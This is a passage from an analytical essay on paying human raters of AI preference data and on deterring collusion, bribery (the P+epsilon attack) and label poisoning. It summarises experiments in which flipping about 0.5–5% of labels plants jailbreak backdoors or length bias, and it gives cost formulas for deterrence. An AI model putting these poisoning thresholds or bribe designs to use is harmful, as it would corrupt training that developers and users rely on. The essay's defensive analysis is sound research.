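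One person with many accounts is a worse problem, since nobody in the coalition has to be persuaded to stay. In the plumber example, good plumbers satisfy 90% of customers and bad ones 15%, and 80% of plumbers are good. Jurca and Faltings let the company choose how much more honesty must pay than lying, so that it can cover a liar's outside incentive. If lying is worth $1 to a customer with a single account, their simple two-report scheme pays about $1.40 on average for an honest report. The payments they list average about $5 if one person controls three of six reports, and nearly $1,800 if that person controls five, so the guarantee with only one honest report is of little practical use. The company also has to guess how many accounts the person has, although Jurca and Faltings think that payments designed for a large coalition will in practice deter smaller ones.

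Kong and colleagues' adjusted scoring leaves the other equilibria in place but makes them pay less than telling the truth. This includes equilibria in which raters choose partly at random, which Jurca and Faltings left out. The change should help with raters who want money and are deciding which equilibrium to aim for, provided the company tells them that honesty pays best.

Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium can change what an attack costs, but it gives a coalition with another aim no reason to report honestly. Suppose the adjusted scheme pays honest raters 2 cents more per label than any other equilibrium. A coalition of 50 raters who give 100 false labels each would earn about $100 less than by reporting honestly if it chose the best-paid alternative, and would lose more if it chose reports that paid worse. Members who want the model to recommend a particular product may well accept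 that loss. Their reports also don't need to be an equilibrium in terms of pay, since the members have their own reason to stick to the plan.

### Coordinating without talking

Raters can sometimes find a shared rule without talking to each other. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that students who only glance at an essay will all notice its length, its formatting, and roughly how many grammatical mistakes it has. These features may reveal little about the essay's quality, but they are easy to observe and agree on.

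In their model, each rater gets two signals about an item. One takes effort to obtain and is informative about quality. The other takes no effort, is the same for every rater, and is unrelated to quality. They prove that if a payment scheme uses only the raters' reports, with no advance information about how the signals behave, it can't guarantee that reporting the signal that takes effort is the best-paid equilibrium. The reports don't reveal which signal the raters used, so a scheme that rewards consistent reports of quality will also reward consistent reports of an irrelevant feature such as length.

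In preference labelling, "prefer the longer answer" would work much like the alphabet rule. If everyone followed it and the company placed the longer answer on the left half the time, raters would earn 0.5 under the multi-task scheme, compared with 0.18 for careful reading. The theorem that no equilibrium in the Dasgupta-Ghosh scheme pays more than truthful reporting doesn't apply here, because it assumes that each rater has only one piece of information about each item, and raters who can see the length have two. Self-interested raters could therefore drift into a shared bias without intending to harm the model. A coalition that does intend to harm it could hide behind that bias if the answers it favours happen to be longer.

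Gao and colleagues recommend against comparing peers with each other when some trusted judgements are available. Instead, the company checks a random fraction of the work against a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, and pays a fixed amount for the rest. Gao and colleagues prove that this requires fewer trusted judgements than combining the checks with any suitable peer-prediction scheme they know of. They also cite an earlier study where this kind of grading system worked well in a large class over three years.

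This method is also much harder for a coalition to beat. Suppose a trusted rater who is right 80% of the time labels one pair in twenty, and the company pays $2 for matching that label. An honest rater earns 0.05 × 0.68 × 200 = 6.8 cents a label, the same as under output agreement. A rater who always prefers the harmful answer earns 2 cents. The loss is 4.8 cents whether the rater acts alone or with half the crowd, because the trusted label doesn't depend on what the other raters say. The company must ensure that the checks cover the coalition's topic and that raters can't tell which pairs it will check.

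### What workers did in an experiment

The best direct evidence on how people find these equilibria is a 2014 experiment in which online workers did worse under peer prediction than under flat pay. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues had 1,988 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, play 861 games. The players in each game were children trick-or-treating at one of two kinds of house, with equal chances of each. One kind gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both gave out gummy bears the rest of the time. Each player secretly received a sweet and reported its type to a clown, who paid each player based on everyone's reports.

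Each game lasted 20 or 30 rounds with the same players. They couldn't talk, but they could see a summary of the others' earlier claims. Each player received $1 plus a bonus equal to their average reward per round. Gao and colleagues inferred the players' strategies with a statistical model, and a simpler count gave almost the same results for the fixed strategies.

| Payment rule | Reward per round if all say the same | Average reward if all are honest | Games ending in a coordinated answer | Games ending with all honest |
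| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three players, matching on M&M's pays most | $1.50 or $1.20 | $0.91 | about 46% on M&M's | about 5% |
| Three players, both matches pay the same | $1.50 | $0.98 | 36% on gummy bears | under 4% |
| Four players, unanimity is not an equilibrium | $0.80 | $0.90 | under 5%, three against one | none |
| Four players, unanimity pays very little | $0.15 | $0.50 | under 2% on M&M's | none |

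In the second version, the two sweets paid the same, but gummy bears were slightly more common, at 55%. Players noticed and settled on gummy bears, and some explained afterwards that they had done so deliberately. They used a small imbalance as their shared rule, which is close to the coordination that easily observed signals make possible.

The four-player versions tested payments in the style of Jurca and Faltings. These payments stopped players from all giving the same answer, and very few groups found the profitable pattern of three against one. But no game ended with everyone honest, and over half the players in the third version gave close to random answers. So removing the most obvious way to collude wasn't enough to get truthful reports, perhaps because the payment table was too complicated for players to see that honesty was a good strategy.

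A fifth group received a flat 90 cents a round, and two thirds of its members told the truth throughout, compared with only 15% to 20% of players across the first, third and fourth versions. But the flat-pay players were also alone and never saw anybody else's claims, so some of their honesty may have come from having nobody to imitate. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that players who stay in the same group for many rounds are in a repeated game, which may have equilibria that a single round lacks, and suggest shuffling the players in future work. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown cite three other studies of peer prediction in which people reported truthfully.

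Mechanical Turk workers can also talk outside the task. Gao and colleagues list five forums where workers compare notes, a site for reviewing employers, and a service that sends alerts about new jobs. The researchers watched the forums to discourage discussion of the experiment. A shared rule could spread quickly through these channels among workers who have never met, but their existence doesn't show that workers use the forums to rig their ratings. Jurca and Faltings describe a similar risk in the picture-labelling game by von Ahn and Dabbish, where a popular blog could tell players to type "a" or "the" for every picture. The game's designers could partly prevent this by banning words that players had already agreed on for a picture, but a company collecting preference labels can't ban an answer such as "left".

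### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

An attacker without allies can bribe raters to cooperate. An ordinary bribe has to cover each rater's lost pay, which under output agreement is only a few cents a label. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe that can cost even less. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, credits the idea to Andrew Miller.

The target is a system in which people vote on whether something is true, and everyone who votes with the majority receives a reward P. An attacker who wants the false answer to win makes a promise to anyone who votes for it. If the false answer loses, the attacker will pay them P plus a small extra amount, ε. If it wins, the attacker pays nothing, because the system itself will reward them. Each voter then faces these payoffs:

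| | You vote for the true answer | You vote for the false answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most others vote for the true answer | P | P + ε |
| Most others vote for the false answer | 0 | P |

Voting for the false answer pays more in both rows, so voters who want money should choose it even if they are certain the attack will fail. The attacker bears the risk of failure, but if every voter chooses the false answer, it wins and the attacker owes nothing.

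The same offer works against output agreement. The attacker names an answer and promises 11 cents to any rater who reports it and fails to match their peer. A rater who accepts gets 10 cents for a match and 11 for a mismatch, while an honest rater gets 10 cents or nothing. Suppose the company buys 10,000 labels on the topic, and half the raters accept. Half of their 5,000 false labels are paired with an honest peer, who disagrees 80% of the time. The attacker then owes 11 cents on 2,000 labels, or $220, but would owe nothing if every rater accepted, because all their answers would match.

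This works only if voters believe the attacker will pay. Buterin suggests that the attacker could put the promise in a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that pays out automatically), have a trusted third party hold the money, or stake a reputation on it. The attacker also needs enough money to pay if the attack fails. In a majority vote among 100 people with a 10-cent reward, at most 49 can vote for the losing side, so $5.39 is enough. In the rating example, $1,100 would cover every possible outcome.

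Rating companies have some protection that a public vote lacks. On a blockchain, everyone can typically see who voted for what, but a rater would have to prove to the attacker which label they gave and that it failed to match, and a screenshot is easy to fake. If the company pays in batches without revealing which labels matched, the raters don't know what the attacker owes them either. The attacker could still offer a smaller unconditional bribe for each false label, but would then have to pay whether or not the attack succeeded.

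Honest raters are another obstacle because they refuse the bribe. If they are the majority, the attack on a public vote fails and the attacker has to pay everyone who accepted. Buterin argues that Bitcoin is open to the same attack, because its miners also get paid only if they back the winning version of the ledger. He notes that Bitcoin has survived anyway, possibly because there are enough altruists that attackers can't be sure of winning.

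A defender could counter-bribe by promising P + ε to those who vote for the true answer if it loses. Each voter then earns slightly more by being in the minority, whichever side that is. Voters who care only about money would split roughly evenly, and the briber whose answer lost would have to pay its supporters. The attack would no longer be free, but the outcome would be close to random. To make voting for the truth pay more again, the defender would have to add more than ε to the payment for every true vote, even when the truth wins. Each time the attacker raises ε, the defender has to pay more, while the raise costs the attacker nothing as long as the attack succeeds.

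Buterin considers a related reply in which the voters coordinate. If the system divides a fixed sum among the majority, the group earns the most when 51% vote for the true answer and 49% for the false one, because it then collects both the reward and the bribe. But each member of the 51% would earn more by switching sides, so the arrangement fails unless something else keeps them from switching.

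He has more hope for deposits. Voters put down a large sum, and those in the minority lose more of it the closer the vote is. The attacker then has to promise more than the deposit, so attacking 100 voters with $100 deposits would need a reserve of about $4,900 instead of $5.39. The attack would still cost nothing if it succeeded. It is also hard to ask raters for deposits, because they could lose money for an honest mistake that put them in the minority.

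Checking raters against trusted labels means an attack is no longer free. In the earlier example, a rater who prefers the harmful answer loses 4.8 cents a label no matter how many others do the same, so the attacker has to cover that loss on every label, even if the attack succeeds. Over 10,000 labels this comes to $480, a modest sum that rises in proportion to what the company pays.

### The disputed vote on a Ukrainian mineral deal

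Some people call the March 2025 vote on Polymarket's Ukraine market an attack on its oracle, the system that supplies a blockchain with information about outside events. Malwa (2025), in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*, reports that the price of "yes" on the $7 million market rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a $750 bond, and the UMA vote happens only if someone disputes the proposal.

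Polymarket admitted that the market had settled too early, because nobody had confirmed a deal. But it defended the voting process, denied that this was a market failure that would justify refunds, and promised clearer rules.

Reports of the voting differ. ForkLog reported that one holder cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, a figure it took from a social-media post whose author also claimed that the holder had made a profit. CoinDesk's *Uma Protocol* page describes a single account with over 1.3 million tokens and says nobody appeared to have made much money. Both figures could be right if that account was one of the three, but neither report establishes this.

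None of these reports mentions a bribe, so the case isn't an example of the P + epsilon attack. If it was manipulation, it looks more like the case of one person with many votes. Even on the larger estimate, the holder had only a quarter of the votes, so others must have voted "yes" too. They might have believed "yes" was correct, or wanted to be on the side they expected to win, and we can't tell which from the vote count alone.

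Polymarket kept using token votes for ambiguous questions. In December 2025, it put another disputed market to a blockchain vote, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). Traders had bet on whether the company would launch its American platform before the end of the year, and disagreed about whether opening it to a small group of testers counted as a launch.

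## How many false labels corrupt a model, and what deterring them would cost

An attacker loses pay on every false label, so deterrence is affordable only if an attack requires many of them. In most experiments since 2023, researchers have corrupted a model by altering 0.5% to 5% of its preference labels, but in some set-ups even 5% was not enough. The training method explains much of the difference. If an attack requires 5% of the labels, a company using output agreement needs a payroll of about $3.8 million to deter one attacker who values success at $100,000. If the attack requires 2%, which better fits the newer results for direct preference optimisation, the company needs $9.4 million.

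The researchers altered public datasets rather than hiring people to lie, so their results measure what false labels do to a model, not whether a company would catch raters who submitted such labels.

### The reward model gives way first

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tried to plant a backdoor in Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, so that the models would comply with harmful requests only when the requests contained a secret phrase. They used about 42,500 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which raters had marked the less harmful of two answers.

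With no false labels, the smaller reward model scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs. Just 212 false labels, or 0.5%, cut this to 42.5% when the question contained the phrase. On ordinary questions it stayed at about 74%, so a normal accuracy test would have shown nothing wrong. The main model took far more false labels to corrupt:

| Share of labels altered | Accuracy of 7B reward model with the phrase | Accuracy of 13B reward model with the phrase | Does the main model comply with harmful requests? |
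| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.3% | 76.3% | No |
| 1% | 42.3% | 42.0% | No |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.5% | No |
| 4% | 30.4% | 31.4% | No |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.7% | Yes |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.4% | Yes, more strongly |

Most of the damage to the reward model occurs by the time 0.5% of the labels are false, while the main model changes abruptly between 4% and 5%. Rando and Tramèr suggest that training already has to tolerate wrong labels because honest raters disagree so often. Falsifying 3% was enough to corrupt the main model when reinforcement learning went through the questions twice, or when the attack covered only one topic, though the harmful answers from the single-topic attack mostly stayed on that topic.

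Rando and Tramèr thought corrupting 5% of the labels might be impractical for a real attacker. In their dataset, 5% is about 2,100 labels, which two or three busy raters could supply.

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model's answers longer in general, without using a secret phrase. Longer answers raise the bill for customers who pay by length. They reversed 5% of the labels in another safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the altered dataset. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and 73% of answers were longer than the unaltered model's. The share of harmful answers rose only from 7.4% to 9.9%, so the model still looked fairly safe.

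In both experiments, the main model learned from the reward model by reinforcement learning. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) used a simpler method, in which the reward model repeatedly picks the best of several answers for the main model to learn from. The altered reward models strongly favoured the planted answers, and the stronger this preference was, the more often the main model gave the answers the attacker wanted.

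### Newer models and training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation trains the main model directly on the labels, so no intermediate stage can absorb the errors. In the best recent comparison, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), Sanderson, Wang and colleagues planted backdoors in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, again using HH-RLHF. With direct preference optimisation, reversing 1.5% of the labels made a small Qwen3 model comply with 92.8% of harmful test requests that contained the trigger phrase, and reversing 2% made it comply with all of them.

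With a reward model and reinforcement learning, reversing 5% of the labels had almost no effect. The attack worked only if the researchers had also altered some of the data for supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Altering 2% of the examples of refusals, about 90 of them, made the false labels effective in the larger models but not in the smallest.

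This may explain why Rando and Tramèr succeeded with 5%. They had also put their altered data into fine-tuning, "out of simplicity", although they say the attack works without doing so. Sanderson and colleagues' results cast doubt on that claim for backdoors that produce harmful answers. Making answers longer is evidently easier, since Wang and colleagues did it with unaltered fine-tuning data.

The need for help from an earlier stage is only partly reassuring, because companies often pay people to write the example answers too. Output agreement can't score that work, since two honest writers rarely produce the same text.

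In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all trained by direct preference optimisation. In one test they altered 3% of the HH-RLHF dataset so that the preferred answers mentioned a particular company or political subject. The increase in mentions, averaged over four subjects, ranged from under one percentage point in one model to 82 points in another. Larger models were not reliably safer. This test gives the attacker more power than most raters have, because the researchers rewrote answers as well as choosing between them. In a second test they swapped the labels on 5% of a different dataset. In all 22 models, answers to questions containing a secret phrase became much less helpful, while honesty declined much less.

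Fu and colleagues also varied the share of altered data from 0.01% to 5% and found that the effect grew exponentially. In their fitted curve for Llama 3 and the word "Tesla", each additional percentage point multiplies the frequency of mentions by 4.2. On that curve, mentions appear in about 0.25% of answers when 1% of the data is altered, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. Such a curve has no threshold, but a researcher who tested only a few shares would probably think it did. The fits are rough, though. The one for Llama 3 and "Trump" predicts mentions in 189% of answers when 3% of the data is altered.

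The length attack also works under direct preference optimisation. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, reversed 5% of the labels for three models with up to 13 billion parameters. Answers became 25% to 44% longer with a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons, and 55% to 163% longer with about 161,000. They then calculated how to get a similar result with fewer reversals. On the larger dataset, this cut the number of reversals by 20% to 30%, to between 3.5% and 4% of the labels. Answers were still longer than normal, but the effect halved in one model. The calculation requires access to the whole dataset, which a rater doesn't have.

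*SAFER* (2025) cites lower figures from other work. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a backdoor by direct preference optimisation, and Wu and colleagues manipulated models by reversing 0.3% of the labels. These figures are probably better treated as the worst case than as typical.

Some reinforcement learning uses no preference labels because a program checks the answers to mathematical or coding problems. Sanderson and colleagues point out that false labels can't affect a method called GRPO when companies use it this way. But companies also use GRPO with reward models trained on raters' preferences. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a paper on image generators, describes how false preferences can then reach the main model through GRPO.

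Changing the training formula helps only a little. In a further test by Fu and colleagues, the average damage was 30.0 points under ordinary direct preference optimisation, 28.6 under a variant designed for noisy labels, and 22.7 under the most resistant variant. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes removing the comparisons that influence the model most, or giving them less weight.

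### Why a small share can be enough

Even when 98% of a company's labels are honest, every label on the questions an attacker targets can be false. In the backdoor experiments, every question containing the secret phrase had a false label, so the training data had no honest labels on such questions to counteract the attack.

An attacker who targets an ordinary topic has to outvote the honest raters who also label it. Suppose honest raters are right 80% of the time and the false labels always favour the worse answer. The worse answer gets half the labels on that topic once 37.5% of them are false. If the topic makes up 5% of all items, these false labels are about 1.9% of the whole dataset, so the overall share can still be similar to that of a backdoor attack.

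Theory also suggests that the honest data opposing the attacker matters most. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculate how many comparisons an attacker has to add to an existing dataset to teach a model a chosen behaviour. For single questions and answers, and a reward model that is a weighted sum of an answer's features, an attacker can always succeed with about

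$$3.6 \times \left(\lambda W^2 + 2Wn\right)$$

added comparisons. Here n is the number of comparisons already in the dataset, W is the size of the weights the attacker wants the reward model to learn, and λ is a constant that discourages large weights. For a fixed target, the number grows in proportion to the existing data. If that data already favours the attacker's target, the attacker doesn't have to add anything.

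The formula gives only an upper limit on how many comparisons an attacker must add, and that limit is much too high to use for pricing. With W = 1, it gives about seven added comparisons for every existing one, while the experiments needed a few for every hundred. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes the result as showing that an attacker needs a number proportional to the dataset, but Nika and colleagues prove only that such a number is enough. Their lower limit for direct preference optimisation subtracts the size of the existing dataset, so it is negative, and therefore uninformative, when the dataset is large.

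Yang and colleagues supply a more useful lower limit for a simple model trained by direct preference optimisation. If the attacker can only reverse existing labels, the number of reversals is at least

$$\frac{G}{2\beta}$$

where G measures how strongly the original training would pull the model away from the attacker's target, and β is a training setting that determines how much one label can pull. If twice as many honest labels pull in the same direction, G roughly doubles and so does the minimum number of reversals. But if hardly any honest labels bear on the target behaviour, G may stay small however large the dataset becomes.

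Theoretical and experimental results conflict on which training method is harder to corrupt. Nika and colleagues find that direct preference optimisation becomes harder to corrupt, relative to reinforcement learning, as the attacker's target moves further from the starting model. Sanderson and colleagues find it much easier to corrupt than reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that Nika and colleagues assume reinforcement learning finds the best model for the corrupted reward. In practice, the main model may never generate the harmful answers that the reward model scores highly.

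In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number hardly changed with model size, although the larger models were trained on far more text. This finding concerns pretraining on large amounts of ordinary text, not training on raters' preference labels, but it raises the possibility that a backdoor also requires a roughly constant number of false labels. The experiments by Rando and Tramèr and by Sanderson and colleagues don't show whether this is true, because neither varied the size of the preference dataset.

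### What an attack costs and what deterring it costs

Suppose a company buys 100,000 labels and an attacker has to invert 5% of them to corrupt the model. At the running example's stake of 3.6 cents a label, inverting those 5,000 labels costs the attacker $180. To deter an attacker who values success at $100,000, the company has to raise the stake to $20 a label.

Under output agreement, a stake of $20 per label requires paying much more than $20 for each honest label. Let B be the bonus for a match and q the chance that two honest raters match. An honest label earns q × B on average and an inverted one earns (1 − q) × B, so the stake, which is the difference between them, is (2q − 1) × B. With q at 0.68, a $20 stake requires a bonus of $55.56, and an honest label earns $37.78 on average. For 100,000 labels, the payroll is about $3.8 million, compared with $6,800 at the original bonus of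 10 cents.

In general, if there are N labels and the attack takes a share f of them, the company needs

$$fN \times (2q-1)B \ge V$$

where V is the value of success to the attacker. The payroll is N × q × B, so the smallest one that deters the attack is

$$\text{payroll} = \frac{Vq}{(2q-1)f}$$

The total payroll needed to deter an attack doesn't depend on the number of labels. A company that buys more labels can pay less for each, because the attacker has to falsify more of them. But halving the share of labels that an attacker must falsify doubles the payroll. The table shows the payroll needed to deter an attacker who values success at $100,000.

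| Share needed | False labels out of 100,000 | Pay the attacker loses at the original stake | Stake needed | Payroll needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 500 | $18 | $200 | $37.8 million |
| 2% | 2,000 | $72 | $50 | $9.4 million |
| 3.5% | 3,500 | $126 | $28.57 | $5.4 million |
| 5% | 5,000 | $180 | $20 | $3.8 million |
| 10% | 10,000 | $360 | $10 | $1.9 million |

The best estimate of the share of false labels needed to plant a backdoor in a model trained by direct preference optimisation is now closer to 2% than 5%. The 5% estimate remains reasonable for attacks that make answers longer. Planting a backdoor under reinforcement learning may well take more than 5% if the fine-tuning data is clean, but nobody has established how much more.

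The payroll also depends on how often honest raters agree. If each is right 90% of the time, two of them agree 82% of the time, and the payroll for a 5% attack falls to about $2.6 million. If each is right 60% of the time, they agree 52% of the time, and the payroll rises to $26 million.

A better payment formula can't reduce these sums much. Under limited liability, the stake on a label is at most what an honest label earns, so no scheme that pays label by label can deter the attack for less than V/f. That minimum is $2 million if the attack takes 5% of the labels and $5 million if it takes 2%.

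### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that an attack is certain to succeed if the attacker supplies the full share of false labels and certain to fail otherwise. An attacker who expects only a 50% chance of success values the attempt half as much, which halves the payroll. The 92.8% in Sanderson and colleagues' experiment is the share of harmful requests the model complied with, not the chance that an attack works. If the model changes gradually as false labels increase, a partial attack may still be worthwhile, and the company has to deter that too.

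It also assumes one attacker who bears the whole cost. Suppose five raters each value the same outcome at $100,000 and each supply 1,000 of the 5,000 false labels. At a stake of $20, each loses $20,000, so joining the attack is well worth it for any rater who expects the other four to take part. The company has to multiply its payroll by five to deter them.

The price of 3.6 cents per inverted label is also an average. Reversing a close call costs a rater almost nothing, so an attack that can rely on close calls costs less than the figures in the table.

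If a backdoor requires a fixed number of false labels instead of a fixed share, the payroll needed to deter an attacker grows with the dataset. Suppose 500 false labels are always enough. With a million labels, f is then 0.05%, and the company needs $378 million to deter the same attacker.

If an attack's success depends on the share of labels that are false, however, buying more honest labels is much cheaper than deterrence. Suppose an attack requires 2% of the labels to be false and the attackers can supply at most 5,000. The company can bring their share below 2% by buying just over 150,000 extra labels from other raters, for about $10,200 at the original rate. This doesn't work if the attackers also get their usual share of the extra work.

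Colluding raters lose less pay on each false label because they match one another, so deterring them takes an even larger payroll. When a fifth of the raters on a topic always prefer the harmful answer, deterring them takes more than twice the payroll needed to deter one rater who does so alone. Output agreement pays for whichever answer is more common, so colluders break even when they make up 37.5% of the raters, the share at which the harmful answer gets half the labels. A coalition large enough to win the vote on a topic therefore loses nothing by lying, and raising the bonus would only increase its pay.

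A lone attacker with a secret phrase, by contrast, loses the full stake, because the peers who rate the same questions are honest. The peers' labels also go into the training data. Output agreement requires at least one peer label per question, but the experiments have none, because in HH-RLHF the person who wrote each question was the only one to compare the answers.

With one false label and one honest label on each question containing the phrase, the harmful answer still gets 60% of the labels on average. With a second honest label, it gets 47%. Collecting three labels per pair instead of one would triple the cost, to $20,400 for 100,000 pairs at the original rate. None of these experiments tested how much protection the extra labels give.

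## Whether bad raters are after the money or after the model

Most of the bad work that researchers have documented has ordinary causes such as haste, confusion or greed. If nearly all bad labels have such causes, a company might solve most of its problem by paying for careful work. Spending millions of dollars to deter attackers is a waste if no rater wants to corrupt the model. But payment schemes don't fix all of the ordinary causes, and a few malicious labels can do more harm than many careless ones.

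### Workers who want the money

Eickhoff and de Vries (2011), in *How Crowdsourcable is Your Task?*, inspected 2,000 small jobs from Mechanical Turk and a similar marketplace, CrowdFlower. To judge whether each worker had made a proper attempt, they used known answers, agreement with other workers, the time taken, and a trick question that was easy for anyone who had looked at the page. They found that 38% of workers cheated on a familiar task, deciding whether web pages were relevant to a search, compared with only 2% on an unfamiliar one that involved judging whether pages suited children and filling in a short survey.

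Eickhoff and de Vries call the cheats "malicious", but they mean people who give quick, generic answers to earn more. The cheating rates support this reading. When workers judged one page against ten different searches, 29% cheated. The rate fell to about 20% when they had to open ten different pages for one search, and to about 17% when both the page and the search kept changing. Extra work puts off someone who wants easy money, but it should matter less to someone who wants to spoil the results.

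Even with these workers, the usual remedies had mixed results. Adding test questions with known answers reduced cheating on the relevance task only from 38% to 29%. Requiring a 99% approval record instead of 95% made little difference, and workers can inflate their records by posting cheap jobs and completing them themselves. Eickhoff and de Vries also cite a 2008 study in which very high pay attracted more inefficient and malicious workers. A company that raises pay to deter corrupting raters may therefore attract more cheats, although paying only for matches should discourage some of them.

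Cheats like these click at random, which damages the labels much less than deliberate lying does. Even if 38% of raters in the running example click at random, the better answer still gets 69% of the labels.

Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, gave 1,000 CrowdFlower workers a survey about their background and previous jobs, and paid each of them 20 cents regardless of their answers. Of these workers, 432 failed at least one of two simple attention checks. Only 335 of the other 568 answered everything perfectly. Five experts sorted the remaining 665 by their behaviour, putting some in two categories:

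| Category | Typical behaviour | Share of the 665 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast deceivers | Typed gibberish or pasted the same text everywhere | More than 70% together with rule breakers |
| Rule breakers | Ignored instructions, such as by giving too few keywords | More than 70% together with fast deceivers |
| Smart deceivers | Followed the format but gave irrelevant answers, such as "one, two, three" | About 13% |
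| Inattentive workers | Gave valid answers but failed an attention check | Just over 6% |
| Ineligible workers | Did not meet the stated requirements | About 2.5% |

The poor workers' answers got worse as the questions demanded more effort, which suggests they were trying to save time. But of the 233 workers who passed the attention checks and still gave flawed answers, more than a fifth were smart deceivers. So some people will take trouble to hide bad work even for 20 cents.

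Gadiraju and colleagues warn that one cannot determine workers' real intentions from their responses. Workers in both studies had little reason to corrupt the results, since hardly anybody stands to gain from false data about a stranger's previous jobs. A company therefore can't use these findings to estimate how many saboteurs to expect when it asks for labels on an election or a war.

### Contractors who let a chatbot do the rating

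Rating work for large AI companies can pay much better, but contractors still cut corners. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* mentions rates above $50 an hour on some assignments. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed three people working on OpenAI projects, some of which have more than 10,000 contractors. Two of them said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI for the work, and one said it happened "all the time". A contractor who admitted using AI told Cox they had "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. Mercor, which hires many of these contractors, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

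Peer prediction would reward raters for copying a chatbot, though this looks like ordinary corner-cutting. Suppose some raters in the running example ask the same chatbot which answer is better and copy its choice. The chatbot is right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of human raters. A copier then matches an honest rater 68% of the time, as often as another honest rater would, and matches other copiers every time. Under output agreement, a copier earns 6.8 cents a label when paired with honest raters and 10 cents when paired with copiers, without reading anything. The payment scheme fails here against raters who want only money, and any bias in the chatbot passes into the labels.

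The companies rely on human reviewers to catch these contractors. According to Cox, reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and unusually fast work, and may not use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. Most of these clues come from written feedback, so a contractor who only has to click on the better answer would be harder to catch.

### Raters without a settled opinion

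Some bad labels have no motive behind them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied two public datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. They compared the scores that the same person gave to very similar items, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of these pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the figure was 36.7%. (Only 20% of all the PRISM pairs were inconsistent, so the higher figure probably reflects many raters with just a few pairs each.)

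Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where a rater had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers attributed 25 cases to the lack of any real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, four to misreading or confusion about the task, and one to a real but unsettled view. They judged the causes themselves, based largely on the type of question. If they are right, paying for careful reading might have prevented the four cases of confusion, but it can't give raters opinions they don't have. Inconsistency also persisted among raters who passed attention checks.

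Ordinary confusion can push a dataset in one direction, much as an attack would. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters scored requests about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. Someone who saw only the labels could therefore mistake confusion for an attack, or the reverse.

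The consistent raters may not have been the better ones, though. A person who scores every request at 100 without reading it is perfectly consistent, and makes the consistent group look stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

A filter for consistency could help an attacker, because a rater who always favours the same side is consistent. If four raters in 100 are trying to corrupt the model and the company removes the less consistent half, those four could make up 8% of the raters who remain.

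### People who want to damage AI systems

Some people openly want to make AI models worse. The organisers of Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and say they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore's *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (2026) explains that the project gives website owners links to hide in their pages. The links lead to a practically endless supply of faulty code, which the organisers hope AI companies will collect and train on. An anonymous insider told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major American AI companies.

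Poison Fountain is part of a wider movement. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who upload false information for future models to learn from, and artists who use a tool called Nightshade to alter their pictures so that models learn less from them. Many of the artists are trying to protect their own work rather than damage AI in general. AI companies filter the data they collect, so it is uncertain how much effect these efforts have.

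These campaigns target text and images on the web, where there is no rater's pay to withhold. They show that some people will work without pay to make models worse, but not that such people take rating jobs.

A fourth contractor, who has worked on models for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes deliberately chose the worst answer to sabotage the training, and at other times chose at random without paying attention. International Business Times quotes the contractor as saying "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse". The account is anonymous and unverified, and appears to be the only public one of sabotage by a paid rater.

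The contractor doubted that the sabotage mattered much, because hundreds of other people were rating the same results. In the deterrence condition, this means that d, the effect on the chance of corruption, was close to zero. Even a small stake should deter a rater who cares only about the result and expects to have almost no effect on it. Perhaps the contractor found the sabotage satisfying in itself, or perhaps they lost no money by giving bad labels. If they were paid hourly, they risked only their job. The case is therefore evidence that some paid raters want to cause corruption, but not that such raters ignore money.

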